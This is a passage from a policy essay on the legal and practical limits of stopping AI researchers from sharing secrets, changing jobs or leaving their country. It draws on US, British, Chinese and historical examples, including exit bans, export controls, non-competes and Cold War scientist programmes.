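*Blake* and *Snepp* each concerned a book, so the courts could easily identify the money that came from the breach. A court would find it much harder to work out how much of a researcher's salary came from a secret and how much from her ability.

### When the secret is that a method fails

Suppose the researcher spends two years on a classified US project and learns that a training method works in small tests but fails at large scale. She then joins a lab that is about to spend $20 million on the same method. She recommends a different method without mentioning the project.

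She has given the lab much of the benefit of the secret while disclosing very little. Standard Form 312 forbids her to divulge classified information, and telling her colleagues that the government had tried the method would clearly violate it. Stating a preference without giving the reason is harder to classify as a disclosure. The government could instead argue that she had misused confidential information. Stevens's dissent in *Snepp* cites a general rule that former employees must give up profits they make by using an employer's confidential information, whether or not they publish it.

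The government could easily prove from its records of her work that she knew about the failure, but proving that she relied on that knowledge would be much harder. Researchers often choose methods partly on instinct, and she might be able to cite a published paper or a small experiment that supported her advice. The government would have a stronger case if she had copied files, told a colleague the real reason, or persuaded the lab to cancel the run without giving a technical reason.

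The government might also have to reveal in court that the method fails. In criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge replace secret evidence with a summary if the defendant can still make her case. Officials might decide that a lawsuit would spread the secret further than the former employee had.

If the government won, a judge could forbid her to disclose the result and might award the money the lab had saved, which could be as much as $20 million if the lab had knowingly benefited. She would still know the result, and an order to stay out of decisions about this one method would show the lab that the method was important. Keeping her out of all decisions about training would hide the secret better, but for a specialist in training that would be close to a job ban.

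Companies face a similar problem, and trade-secret law can help them, for example by protecting the knowledge that an expensive process does not work. Some American courts go further and apply the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets a judge delay an employee's move to a new job if the employee could not do that job without using the old employer's secrets. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a manager who knew PepsiCo's plans for sports drinks accepted a job at Quaker, which made Gatorade. A federal appeals court upheld an order that kept him out of the job for about five months.

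The doctrine would be of little use against a lab in California. A state appeals court rejected it in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because it would impose a non-compete that the employee had never signed. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also forbids judges to restrict someone's employment merely because of what she knows. Judges need evidence that she has misused a secret or threatens to.

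Waymo had such evidence when it sued Uber in 2017. It accused the engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 files before he left, and a judge in California ordered Uber to keep him from working on lidar, the laser sensors at issue. A researcher who only remembers a negative result leaves no record of downloads. No US court appears to have used inevitable disclosure to keep a former official out of a job because of classified knowledge.

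### How someone under a secrecy duty can object

A researcher who believes that a secret project is dangerous cannot simply tell the public. If the government also stopped her from resigning, she would depend entirely on lawful ways of reporting her concerns. Standard Form 312 preserves those ways of reporting. Since 2013 it has contained two paragraphs that make whistleblower laws "controlling" over the agreement, according to ClearanceJobs' *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement SF 312* (2013).

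US law protects most federal employees who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". If the information is classified, they must take it to an authorised recipient, such as their agency's inspector general, not to a newspaper. Intelligence staff have a separate procedure for urgent concerns. An inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint is credible, and the agency head then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees.

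An evaluator who handles only unclassified material may have more freedom. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), an air marshal had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from some flights. The Supreme Court held that whistleblower law could protect him, because only an agency regulation, not a statute, had forbidden the disclosure. An evaluator could rely on this ruling if her agency suppressed an alarming test result. Her case would be weaker if the result contained a lab's trade secrets, because a federal statute forbids officials to disclose those without authority.

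The law also suits some warnings about AI better than others. It would easily cover a report that managers had skipped a legally required test, but it might not cover a warning that a model could escape human control in a few years, because judges consider how likely and how imminent a danger is.

Even a protected employee could lose her clearance, and with it her job. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. Congress has since barred agencies from revoking clearances in retaliation, but employees must generally appeal within the executive branch.

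British law offers less protection. Whistleblowers lose their statutory protection if the disclosure is a crime, and the main whistleblowing law excludes intelligence staff. In *R v Shayler* (2002), a former MI5 officer who had given documents to a newspaper argued that he had acted in the public interest. The House of Lords held that the Official Secrets Act contains no such defence. He could have taken his concerns to designated officials, or asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. In 2020, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended a public-interest defence and an independent commissioner for complaints, but Parliament included neither in the National Security Act 2023.

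In both countries, the officials who receive a complaint would need advisers with the right clearance who could judge whether a training run was dangerous. Few such experts work for governments, and some might have worked on the project the complaint is about.

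## Can researchers be stopped from going abroad?

A researcher who has signed a secrecy agreement can normally still live and work in any country that will admit her, unless her own country restricts her from leaving. China has applied such restrictions to staff of private AI companies since 2025. It has published some of the rules, but most accounts of how officials use them come from unnamed sources in news reports.

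### China's controls on AI staff

In March 2025 some DeepSeek employees began handing in their passports, soon after the company's R1 model, released that January, drew worldwide attention. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, published in 2026, dates this to "earlier this year", but Harris and Harris had already cited the passport reports in 2025. The stated reason was that staff might see information that could count as a state or commercial secret. Nobody has published an order requiring this, and The Next Web describes a practice presented sometimes as company policy and sometimes as government guidance.

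In December 2025 Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency called two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, who were both based in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited three unnamed people. In April the government ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

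In May 2026 Bloomberg, again citing unnamed sources, reported a much wider control, under which people doing advanced AI work of strategic importance at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, notes that China had long held the passports of academics and state-company executives, but that extending control to private firms was new. The report did not establish whether officials chose people by seniority or by the work they did.

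Article 13 of China's published rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, forbids investors to transfer banned technology to another country by sending technical staff there, organising people to work there, or providing guidance or training. Investors need a licence to transfer restricted technology in these ways. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks this closes a loophole, because some investors had regarded moving engineers abroad as a legal grey area.

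The article applies to investors, including individuals living in China, according to the translation in Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*. A founder who moved her research team to Singapore could therefore violate it. An engineer who resigned and took a job at a Singaporean company would not obviously be investing, so the government would need another legal basis to stop her from leaving.

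### The legal basis for keeping people in China

The broadest legal basis for stopping researchers from going abroad is Article 12 of China's Exit and Entry Administration Law, which took effect in 2013. It lets central government departments bar a citizen from leaving if they decide that her departure might endanger national security or interests, even if she has committed no offence. It also covers criminal suspects and people whom a court has ordered to stay because of an unfinished civil case.

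Under China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, people in posts that officials have designated as involving state secrets need approval to go abroad. The authorities must refuse it if the trip would endanger national security or seriously harm national interests. After leaving such a post, people face a waiting period during which they may not leave the country or take a new job in breach of the secrecy rules. Official guidance generally sets the period at one to two years for ordinary posts, two to three for important ones and three to five for the most sensitive.

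That waiting period combines an exit control with a job ban, and it could apply to an AI researcher at a private company if she did classified work for the state. It is not known how many of the people in the Bloomberg reports have this status. Knowing a company's commercial secrets would not be enough to give them this status, so it matters that DeepSeek's staff were given a mixed explanation.

Holding someone's passport is also legally different from an exit ban. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explain that a ban is enforceable at the border only when a competent authority has made a formal decision and told the immigration service. An employer that collects passports is applying an internal rule. China's Passport Law forbids anyone to withhold a passport unlawfully, so an engineer with no designated post might have a case for getting hers back. But she would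 have to bring it against her employer, and perhaps against the officials who asked the employer to collect the passport.

### New rules and wider controls since September 2026

A State Council regulation, Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September 2026 and created an exit ban aimed at technology. Article 4 allows the commerce ministry and other central departments to stop a Chinese citizen who has broken export control or technology trade rules from leaving the country, if the violation may endanger industrial or technological security. This ban has no time limit, although bans on the article's other grounds are limited to between six months and three years. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text with a translation.

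Song and Guan conclude that the authorities cannot ban someone from leaving under this clause merely because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), from a Japanese body that advises companies on trade controls, reads Article 4 more widely. It links the article to the Manus case and finds a clear basis for banning people who may threaten national security, even if they have broken no specific rule. The wording favours Song and Guan, since the technology clause begins by describing a violation. The disagreement may matter little in practice, because officials can still use the broader power in the 2013 law.

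The authority that imposes a ban must normally give the person written reasons and tell her how to challenge it. It can withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher might learn of the ban only at the airport. Ryuta Hamamoto, who works for a company that sells export-control software, found no reported use of the technology clause by 6 November (*China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, 2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will learn how China uses its "wide remit" only once there are cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

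Two weeks after the order took effect, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. Its unnamed sources did not know whether this applied to the families of everyone already restricted, and the ministry it asked did not respond. The technology clause in Order No. 841 could not justify the requirement, because a spouse who has never handled the technology has not broken any export rule. Officials may be relying on the 2013 law, or only on the executives' wish to stay on good terms with them.

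The next change could make violations easier to commit. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed to control exports of 40 more technologies, of which 23 concern AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. For the largest models, the draft covers unpublished source code, model designs and training techniques as well as weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would qualify if it met any one of these tests:

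- its training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which no released Chinese model is thought to have done;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, or weights, as four Chinese models do;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures, which include performance, usage and safety.

The draft would not cover technology that a company had already made public. Exporters had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies at once, while the ministry took comments on the draft controls for a month. If the ministry adopts the controls, an engineer who described an unpublished training method to a foreign lab could break the rules even if she sent no files, and officials could then use the technology clause against her. This is an inference, because the draft and the text containing that clause do not refer to each other.

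### Earlier bans on people who knew secrets

Soviet citizens needed an exit visa to leave the country, and the authorities often refused one to people who had done secret work. Naum Meiman, a mathematician, had done calculations for the nuclear weapons programme in the early 1950s. He applied to emigrate in the mid-1970s, and the government kept refusing until 1988, more than thirty years after that work. In 1972 the Soviet Union also began requiring emigrants to repay the cost of their university education, which few could afford. The charge resembled a repayment bond, but the emigrants had never agreed to it. The government stopped collecting it the following year under American pressure.

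Russia kept a milder version of the secrecy ban after 1991. Someone who had accepted travel restrictions in return for access to top-secret material could lose the right to go abroad for five years after last using that material, and a commission could extend the ban to ten years. Leonid Bartik resigned in 1996 from a state company that developed rockets. He wanted to visit his sick father in Germany, but the authorities refused him a passport for foreign travel until 2001.

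In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights found that a ban on private trips abroad violated Bartik's right to leave his country, which Protocol No. 4 to the European Convention protects. It ruled the same way in *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), about a former officer who had worked at the Baikonur space launch site. The Court did not see how such a ban protected secrets, because a person who wanted to pass them on could do so without leaving the country. These bans had made more sense when the state also censored letters and controlled all contact with foreigners. Russia had promised to abolish them when it joined the Council of Europe in 1996.

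This reasoning applies directly to an AI insight that one expert can explain to another in ten minutes. It applies less clearly when a state wants to stop a researcher from spending years at a foreign lab, where she would use know-how that she could not send in a message. Bartik wanted to see his father, so the Court did not have to decide whether Russia could have stopped him from taking a job with a foreign rocket company. A government that banned travel for this reason would still have to explain why banning only the job was not enough.

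Britain has not ratified Protocol No. 4, so these judgments do not bind it directly. British ministers can refuse or withdraw a passport in the public interest. Under the National Security Act 2023, they can also forbid a person to leave the country without permission, for a year at a time. They must reasonably believe that the person has taken part in threatening activity for a foreign power, and a court must agree. Passing a lab's trade secrets to a foreign state could qualify, but accepting a job at a private company in California would not.

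Under a 2022 change in the law, Taiwan requires people who work on designated core technologies with state funding above a set level to get approval before visiting mainland China. The designated technologies include advanced chip-making processes. The rule normally continues for three years after a person leaves the job or the funding ends, and people who break it can be fined NT$2 million to NT$10 million (very roughly $60,000 to $300,000). It does not cover other destinations, so a chip engineer can travel to San Francisco without approval. Unlike DeepSeek's employees, people covered by the rule know in advance that state funding comes with this restriction.

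### The detention of Qian Xuesen

For five years, the United States kept one of its best rocket scientists from leaving the country, and it still has a regulation that could be used in the same way. Even so, China's reported curbs have led some Western writers to treat exit controls as foreign to democracies. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, calls it "unthinkable" that Western governments should restrict researchers as heavily as China does.

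Qian Xuesen, a Chinese citizen, was a professor at the California Institute of Technology. He had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the US military during the Second World War. In June 1950 the Army withdrew his security clearance because of alleged Communist links, which he denied. He could no longer do much of his work, and he decided to return to China with his family.

That August, customs officers seized his luggage, which contained many technical papers, and the immigration service ordered him not to leave the country. In September it arrested him and held him for about two weeks. The government then began proceedings to deport him as a former Communist and won a deportation order in 1951, but did not carry it out. It wanted to expel him because it thought he was disloyal, but also to keep him because of what he knew.

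Qian taught at Caltech for the next few years. Although he was never convicted of a crime, he was under orders to stay within Los Angeles County and report regularly to immigration officials. The United States let him leave in 1955, during talks with China about Americans held there.

### Could the United States hold a researcher today?

Qian's case began under controls that dated from the two world wars. Congress re-enacted them in 1952 in what is now 8 U.S.C. 1185. That section makes it unlawful for a non-citizen to leave the country except under reasonable rules set by the president, and the government no longer has to show that there is a war or an emergency. The implementing regulation, 8 CFR 215.3, lists eleven categories of non-citizen whose departure counts as "prejudicial to the interests of the United States". Five could plausibly cover an AI researcher.

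| Category | Key words in the regulation | Who might fall within it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | "believed likely to disclose to unauthorized persons" information about national defence | Someone who has worked on a military AI system |
| (b) | "activities of any kind designed to obstruct" the national defence | Someone leaving to join a hostile state's weapons programme |
| (h) | "needed in the United States in connection with any investigation" | A member of staff at a lab that has lost its model weights |
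| (i) | "technical or scientific training and knowledge" that an enemy or potential enemy might use | A leading researcher who has never held a government secret |
| (k) | "circumstances of a similar character" | Anyone whose case resembles one of the others |

The other six cover people who would undermine allied defence plans, rebels, men who have not registered for military service, fugitives, witnesses in criminal cases, and people who may be leaving against their will.

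Category (i) fits Qian almost exactly, and it concerns what a person is able to do rather than what the person has done. The government would have to argue that an enemy might use a researcher's knowledge to defeat American or allied military operations. That would be easier to argue about an expert in AI for cyberattacks moving to a Chinese state laboratory than about a chatbot specialist moving to Paris.

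An officer who believes a traveller falls within a category must temporarily stop her from leaving and give her a written order. The order becomes final unless she asks for a hearing within 15 days. The regulation covers permanent residents as well as people on temporary visas, so it could apply to much of the staff at American labs. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, though some are now citizens.

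Hamamoto compares American, Japanese and Chinese law and lists the United States as having no provision on the departure of people who hold technology, but this overlooks the regulation. There appears to be no recent public case in which the government used category (i) against a scientist. A researcher who challenged such an order could rely on the constitutional right to due process, which also protects non-citizens in the country, and argue that the category is too vague. The Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

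American citizens have more protection. The regulation does not apply to them, and in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958) the Supreme Court treated the right to travel as part of the liberty that due process protects. But section 1185 also generally requires a citizen to carry a valid passport when she leaves, so the government can make her departure unlawful by revoking her passport.

The main authority on revoking a passport to protect national security is *Haig v. Agee* (1981). Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living abroad, had announced a campaign to expose the agency's staff and had published names, including those of people working under cover. The State Department revoked his passport, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision by seven votes to two. The current regulation still allows revocation when a person's activities abroad are causing, or are likely to cause, "serious damage to the national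 security or the foreign policy" of the United States.

*Agee* would help the government against a researcher who had said that she would publish classified test methods from abroad. It would be much less help against one who wanted to join a lab in London, because the Court relied on what Agee was doing and on its likely consequences. The government would have to show that ordinary work for a foreign employer would cause similar damage, which it might be able to do if the employer were a Chinese military institute.

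Citizens who hold a security clearance must normally report private foreign trips in advance and get approval. Someone who travels anyway risks losing her clearance and her job, but the trip itself is not a crime. The duty ends when she leaves her cleared post.

### Export controls on what people know and do

The United States more often restricts what researchers share than where they travel. Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, even in conversation, counts as exporting it to that person's country of nationality. The rule does not cover sharing with permanent residents, or fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish.

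A lab that wants to show controlled technology to a Chinese employee must therefore usually apply for a licence. Each application covers one person, who cannot have access to the technology while officials consider the application, according to Just Security. For military technology, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. The order that made Anthropic cut off its foreign staff in June 2026 used the same kind of licence requirement. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June after about two weeks of talks, but could issue a similar one for another model.

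These restrictions limit what a foreign researcher can learn while she is in the country, but they don't stop her from leaving. They may encourage her to leave if they keep her away from interesting work.

Export law can also apply to Americans abroad. An American who explains controlled technology to colleagues in London has exported it, just as if she had mailed it to them on a hard drive. Her general skill at training models is not controlled technology, however, and the United States does not appear to have a general export control on frontier training methods. In January 2025 it introduced an export control on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but withdrew it that May.

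Since October 2022, "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents and anyone physically in the United States, have needed a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at factories in China, even if they use no American technology. An American engineer may move to Shanghai, but she may not repair machines in an advanced chip factory there without a licence. A wilful breach can bring up to 20 years in prison. Several companies pulled American staff out of Chinese factories within days of the rule's introduction.

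South Korea's limits on moves to foreign competitors depend on an engineer's contract with her employer, but this rule applies without one. Congress or the Commerce Department could extend the rule to training frontier models for Chinese companies. The department has already warned that US persons may need a licence to support AI training that they know is for weapons of mass destruction or Chinese military intelligence. A general ban on AI work for Chinese labs would be harder to enforce than the current rule, since a researcher can give useful advice without visiting a factory. But it would be far easier to defend than an exit ban, because researchers would remain free to travel and to work for almost anyone else.

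### What visas can and cannot do

A government has other ways to influence researchers who need its permission to stay. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled workers in the United States, normally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor after her job ends. If she goes abroad with an expired visa, she must get another before she can return, and courts rarely review a consul's refusal. So she may skip a conference in Beijing even though nobody has forbidden her to go.

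This leverage is limited because the government can only threaten to send her away or keep her out. If it wants to keep her knowledge from a rival, deporting her defeats the purpose, as American officials found with Qian. Using the threat to keep her in a particular job would also risk the kind of legal coercion that the Supreme Court described in *Kozminski*.

Offering permission to stay in return for service works better, and the United States already does this with doctors. Foreign doctors who train there on exchange visas must usually go home for two years before they can settle. Since 1994, Congress has let state health departments recommend waiving this rule for doctors who agree to work for three years in an area that is short of doctors. A doctor who leaves early without a good reason faces the two-year requirement again. Doctors accept this obligation voluntarily, and another employer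 can't simply pay it off.

Congress could offer AI researchers a similar bargain, such as faster permanent residence in exchange for three years at a public testing institute. The offer would appeal most to people from India and China, who may have to wait many years for it otherwise. The institute would have to limit them to unclassified work at first, and it would lose this means of keeping them once they had permanent residence.

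### Why companies are easier to hold than people

Redwood Research's case that a frontier lab could not leave the United States rests on the president's powers over property. Without any new law, he can tighten export controls on AI chips and use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, including transfers of model weights. These powers control things rather than people, which is why Redwood accepts that they "probably don't prevent individuals leaving with their private money".

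The essay's concession looks right for American citizens, because the emergency powers act exempts transactions that are ordinarily part of travel, such as buying a plane ticket or paying for somewhere to live. The president therefore cannot easily use the act to stop someone from traveling. The concession may go too far for non-citizens, because the essay leaves out the departure regulation.

Redwood argues that researchers who left without their company would not be much of a threat. They would have no model weights and few chips, and the government could press chip manufacturers not to supply them. Redwood thinks that what they had memorised would probably not let them compete with American labs, unless their company was already very far ahead. This is plausible if they try to start again from nothing, but much less reassuring if they join a foreign lab that already has chips, money and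 a good model, and lacks only what they know.

### The test in international law

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict this right only if the restriction meets all of these conditions:

- the law provides for it;
- it is necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others;
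- it is consistent with the other rights in the treaty.

The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in 1999 that a restriction must also be proportionate and the least intrusive way of achieving its aim. It gave the example that a state fails this test if it prevents someone from leaving "merely on the ground that he or she is the holder of 'State secrets'".

An unpublished demand for a researcher's passport would probably fail the first condition. China's Order No. 841 is more likely to meet it, but a ban with no time limit, on someone who may not learn the reasons, would be hard to call proportionate. The American category for people with scientific training is clearly set out in published law, but using it on someone merely because she was skilled would be hard to justify as necessary. Taiwan's rule is easier to defend because it covers one destination, although the authorities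 would still need a good reason to refuse a particular trip. A short ban on a named employee while police investigated a theft of model weights would be the most likely to meet all the conditions.

Few researchers could enforce the test. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that its main provisions do not by themselves create rights that people can enforce in American courts. Neither the United States nor Britain lets individuals complain to the Committee, so a researcher barred from leaving either country would have to rely on domestic law.

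## Have these restrictions kept people and knowledge in place?

A government needs to keep its researchers, have them work well, and continue to recruit other good ones. Restricting their freedom to leave can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others. Nobody appears to have measured any of these outcomes for frontier AI researchers, and no public figures show how China's travel controls have affected its labs. The nearest evidence concerns pilots, inventors and weapons scientists, most of whom earned far less than frontier AI researchers do.

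### Bonuses and service obligations

Military pilots, like AI researchers, have private employers who want to hire them, and RAND has modelled how well the Air Force's bonuses persuade them to stay. RAND's researchers use real officers' careers to estimate how much those officers value military pay, civilian pay and the freedom to change their minds later. They then change the bonus in the model and count how many officers stay. Mattock and Arkes write in *The Dynamic Retention Model for Air Force Officers* that this approach suits bonuses that carry a service commitment, because officers who accept one give up some of their freedom to change their minds. RAND has also used the model to estimate how many pilots the Air Force would lose if airlines raised pay and hired more pilots, and how much larger its bonuses would have to be to prevent those losses.

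These estimates come from simulations, not trials, so they depend on assumptions about how people decide. In *Better Models for Specialized Career Fields*, Kruchkow, an Air Force captain, argues that the service does not understand how pilots make career decisions. He reports that pilot retention rose from 46% to 51% during the COVID-19 pandemic, but that the service was still 2,000 pilots short despite bonuses of up to $400,000. The maximum bonus had reached $600,000 by April 2026 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026).

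After the September 2001 attacks, the Air Force kept paying pilots bonuses to stay even while a stop-loss order let it stop them from leaving. About 5,000 pilots were receiving up to $25,000 a year. An official quoted in *Another Look at Pilot Retention* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002) said that stop-loss had "only a temporary effect on the pilot force". Pilots could leave once the order ended, so the Air Force still had to give them a reason to stay.

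A pilot on $50,000 a year would need twelve years to earn $600,000, and even that is less than half of OpenAI's reported average stock award for 2025.

The evidence on scholarships is thinner. NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026) gives a placement rate of 95.3%, which measures how many graduates found a qualifying job but not how long they kept it. NSF also published survey answers from 184 people who had recently completed their required service. Seventy had left their first position within two years, and 41 had stayed for more than three. The survey understates how many stayed in government because it counted people who moved to a different job at the same agency as having left. However, it also excluded people who never completed their service, which could make retention look higher.

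Congress's audit office, the GAO, had already warned in *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022) that too few scholarship recipients answered these surveys to show reliably how long graduates stay. Between 32% and 50% responded from 2014 to 2019. The programme has since changed its data system to track retention, but too late for the 2025 report.

In the latest evaluation of CyberCorps, 72% of supervisors said that its graduates were better employees than others in similar posts. But universities choose the students competitively, so the graduates might have done just as well without a service obligation. Graduates from 2020 to 2025 earned about $85,000 a year on average, and few had doctorates, so the results are more relevant to junior government engineers than to senior lab researchers.

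### What happened when Michigan allowed non-competes

The best evidence on job bans comes from Michigan, which apparently made non-competes enforceable by accident in March 1985. A reform of the state's competition law repealed a 1905 statute that had made them void. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis did not mention non-competes, and two Michigan employment lawyers later said that the change had taken lawyers by surprise. Because the change was unrelated to how often employers' staff were leaving, researchers could treat it as a natural experiment.

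In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (2008), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming followed 98,468 inventors who had patented in Michigan, or in ten other states that did not enforce non-competes, before Michigan's law changed. Patents usually list the inventor's employer, so the researchers counted a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer. They then compared the change in how often inventors moved in Michigan with the change in the other states.

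A working paper found that, outside the car industry, Michigan inventors changed employers 19.8% less often than the comparison predicted. Later writers usually cite the version published in 2009 for a smaller drop of about 8%. The working paper found a stronger effect on inventors who specialised in a narrow technical field. Most employers who want a speech-recognition specialist compete with her current one, whereas a general programmer can find work in an unrelated industry.

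Frontier AI researchers are specialists too, so a non-compete might affect them more than it affected the average Michigan inventor. But they have more money and better offers. The Michigan study predicted that inventors whom other companies valued highly would have more bargaining power when an employer threatened to sue. A lab hiring such a person could pay her legal costs, or pay her to wait until the restriction ended.

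The effect also depended on the courts. One of the Michigan lawyers rated the chances of enforcing a non-compete at 1 out of 10 before the change and 8 just after it. He thought they later fell to between 4 and 6 as judges grew tired of these cases.

Newer studies also suggest that non-competes keep people in their jobs. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) found that after Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, mobility rose by about 11% and new hires' pay by about 4%. *Ties that Truly Bind* (Garmaise, 2011) covers corporate executives, who are probably the closest to AI researchers in pay. It found that executives changed jobs less and earned less where courts enforced non-competes more strictly. None of these studies covers a group as small and sought-after as the few hundred people who know how to train frontier models. The studies make it likely that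 an enforceable restriction would delay some moves, but they can't show how many.

### Do restrictions drive good people away?

In *Regional disadvantage?*, a later study of the same change, Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found that Michigan's non-competes also drove some inventors to states where employers could not enforce them. The effect was strongest among people who collaborated more and whose work had more impact. A government that uses a ban to hold its best researchers may therefore lose them even if it keeps its average ones.

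The comparison between Michigan's non-competes and a federal ban has limits. An inventor could escape a non-compete by moving to California, but she could escape a federal ban only by leaving the country, and she might need a visa to work abroad. A ban could also deter good people from joining the government, which the Michigan studies can't show because they follow people who were already working.

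The departures that jhallard predicts at a lab under government pressure would probably begin with senior researchers on AI alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Many of them have strong convictions and can afford to give up their shares. Such considerations have mattered before. OpenAI attracted leading researchers as a non-profit when it could offer little financial reward, and some of its senior staff later left over safety disagreements to found Anthropic. But nobody has tested the prediction under real compulsion.

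People do accept long commitments when they get something they value in return. Thousands of US Army officer cadets have agreed to serve three extra years in exchange for their choice of branch or posting, or for graduate study. A state AI project might similarly offer guaranteed computing power or control over a research topic, which a wealthy researcher might value more than a bonus.

The government also has to provide the jobs it offers. Defense One (2025) reported that agencies such as NASA withdrew job offers from CyberCorps students in 2025. This may have put off later applicants, but the programme paused new enrolment that autumn, so its figures cannot show how many.

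China could face a similar problem with scientists considering a return from abroad. The Australian Institute of International Affairs essay argues that China's restrictions may help it keep important AI staff, but that people thinking of returning should remember that they may not be able to leave again. The essay cites Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to head a lavishly funded AI institute in Beijing. He moved before the current controls on private companies, so later decisions by people like him would be a better test of whether the controls deter scientists from returning.

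### German specialists after the Second World War

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union and the United States both recruited German engineers and scientists, but the Soviet Union relied much more on force. On 22 October 1946, Soviet soldiers rounded up specialists across the Soviet zone of Germany and put them on trains with their families. The American programme, Operation Paperclip, mostly used contracts.

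| | Taken to the Soviet Union in October 1946 | Brought to the United States under Paperclip |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Roughly 2,500 specialists, plus several thousand relatives | About 1,600 specialists by the end of the programme; families followed |
| Contracts | Most had no real choice; many learned their terms only after the move | Usually six months to a year at first, then longer |
| Custody | Supervised settlements, with no right to go home | Military supervision at first; ordinary immigrant status for many from about 1949 |
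| Main contribution | Help with copying the V-2 missile; a major aircraft engine | Ballistic missiles, the first US satellite and the Saturn V rocket |
| Release | Mostly between 1950 and 1954 | Could go home when a contract ended; many became citizens |

The main group of German rocket engineers in the Soviet Union worked under Helmut Gröttrup, who had helped develop the V-2's guidance system. In 1947 they helped find a fault that was sending test missiles off course. Soviet managers then housed them on an island in a lake north-west of Moscow and asked them for new missile designs, but told them little about what Soviet engineers were building. None of the Germans' designs went into production.

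In the early 1950s, Soviet managers took the Germans off secret work and let their knowledge go out of date before sending them home. This waiting period protected Soviet secrets fairly well. British and American intelligence officers questioned many of the Germans on their return and learned much about the late 1940s, but far less about current Soviet missiles.

Aircraft engineers working under compulsion produced more valuable work. In Kuibyshev, now Samara, a largely German team under the Austrian engineer Ferdinand Brandner developed the turboprop engine that became the NK-12. Later versions still power Russia's Tu-95 bombers. By Brandner's account, the authorities had promised to let the team go home once it finished the engine. This is evidence against jhallard's claim that a state cannot compel people to try their best, although the promise of release gave the engineers a strong reason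 to succeed.

Paperclip staff were not entirely free either. Wernher von Braun and more than 100 colleagues went to Fort Bliss in Texas, where they initially had no visas and could not leave the base without an escort. Many had agreed to go because Germany was in ruins and they had few other prospects. US officials played down some recruits' Nazi records to get them into the country.

For several years the Army gave von Braun's team little to build. The team did its most important work after it moved to Alabama in 1950 and gained control of large projects. By then many of its members were becoming permanent residents, and they had much to gain from the programme's success.

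The difference in results does not prove that free staff work better. The United States had recruited von Braun and most of his senior colleagues, and the Soviet Union had its own rocket designers, who wanted to learn from the Germans and then replace them. Gröttrup's team might have achieved more if Soviet managers had trusted it with their real plans. But the managers distrusted the team partly because they were holding the engineers by force. They had to assume that captives would eventually go home and talk, so they kept them away from the most important work. A government that held AI researchers against their will would have the same reason to keep them away from its best models.

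The case of the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe shows how much knowledge a person can take with him after years in custody. The Soviet Union captured him in 1945, put him to work on centrifuges for enriching uranium, and released him in 1956 without any papers. Two years later he began rebuilding the machine from memory at the University of Virginia, and by 1960 he had succeeded. His knowledge was still extremely valuable because centrifuge design had changed slowly outside the Soviet Union.

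### Paying weapons scientists to stay

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their skills to hostile states. They could not forbid the scientists to leave Russia, so they paid them to do peaceful research at home. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, and it began funding projects in 1994.

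The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) judged that the center was improving international security. But most of the scientists it funded still worked for weapons institutes, and the National Academies noted that these scientists might be spending some of their time on weapons research. One critic told the Lincoln Daily News (2011) that supporting those institutes had probably cancelled out whatever good the center did. The center's director replied that it had helped create a civilian research community almost from nothing.

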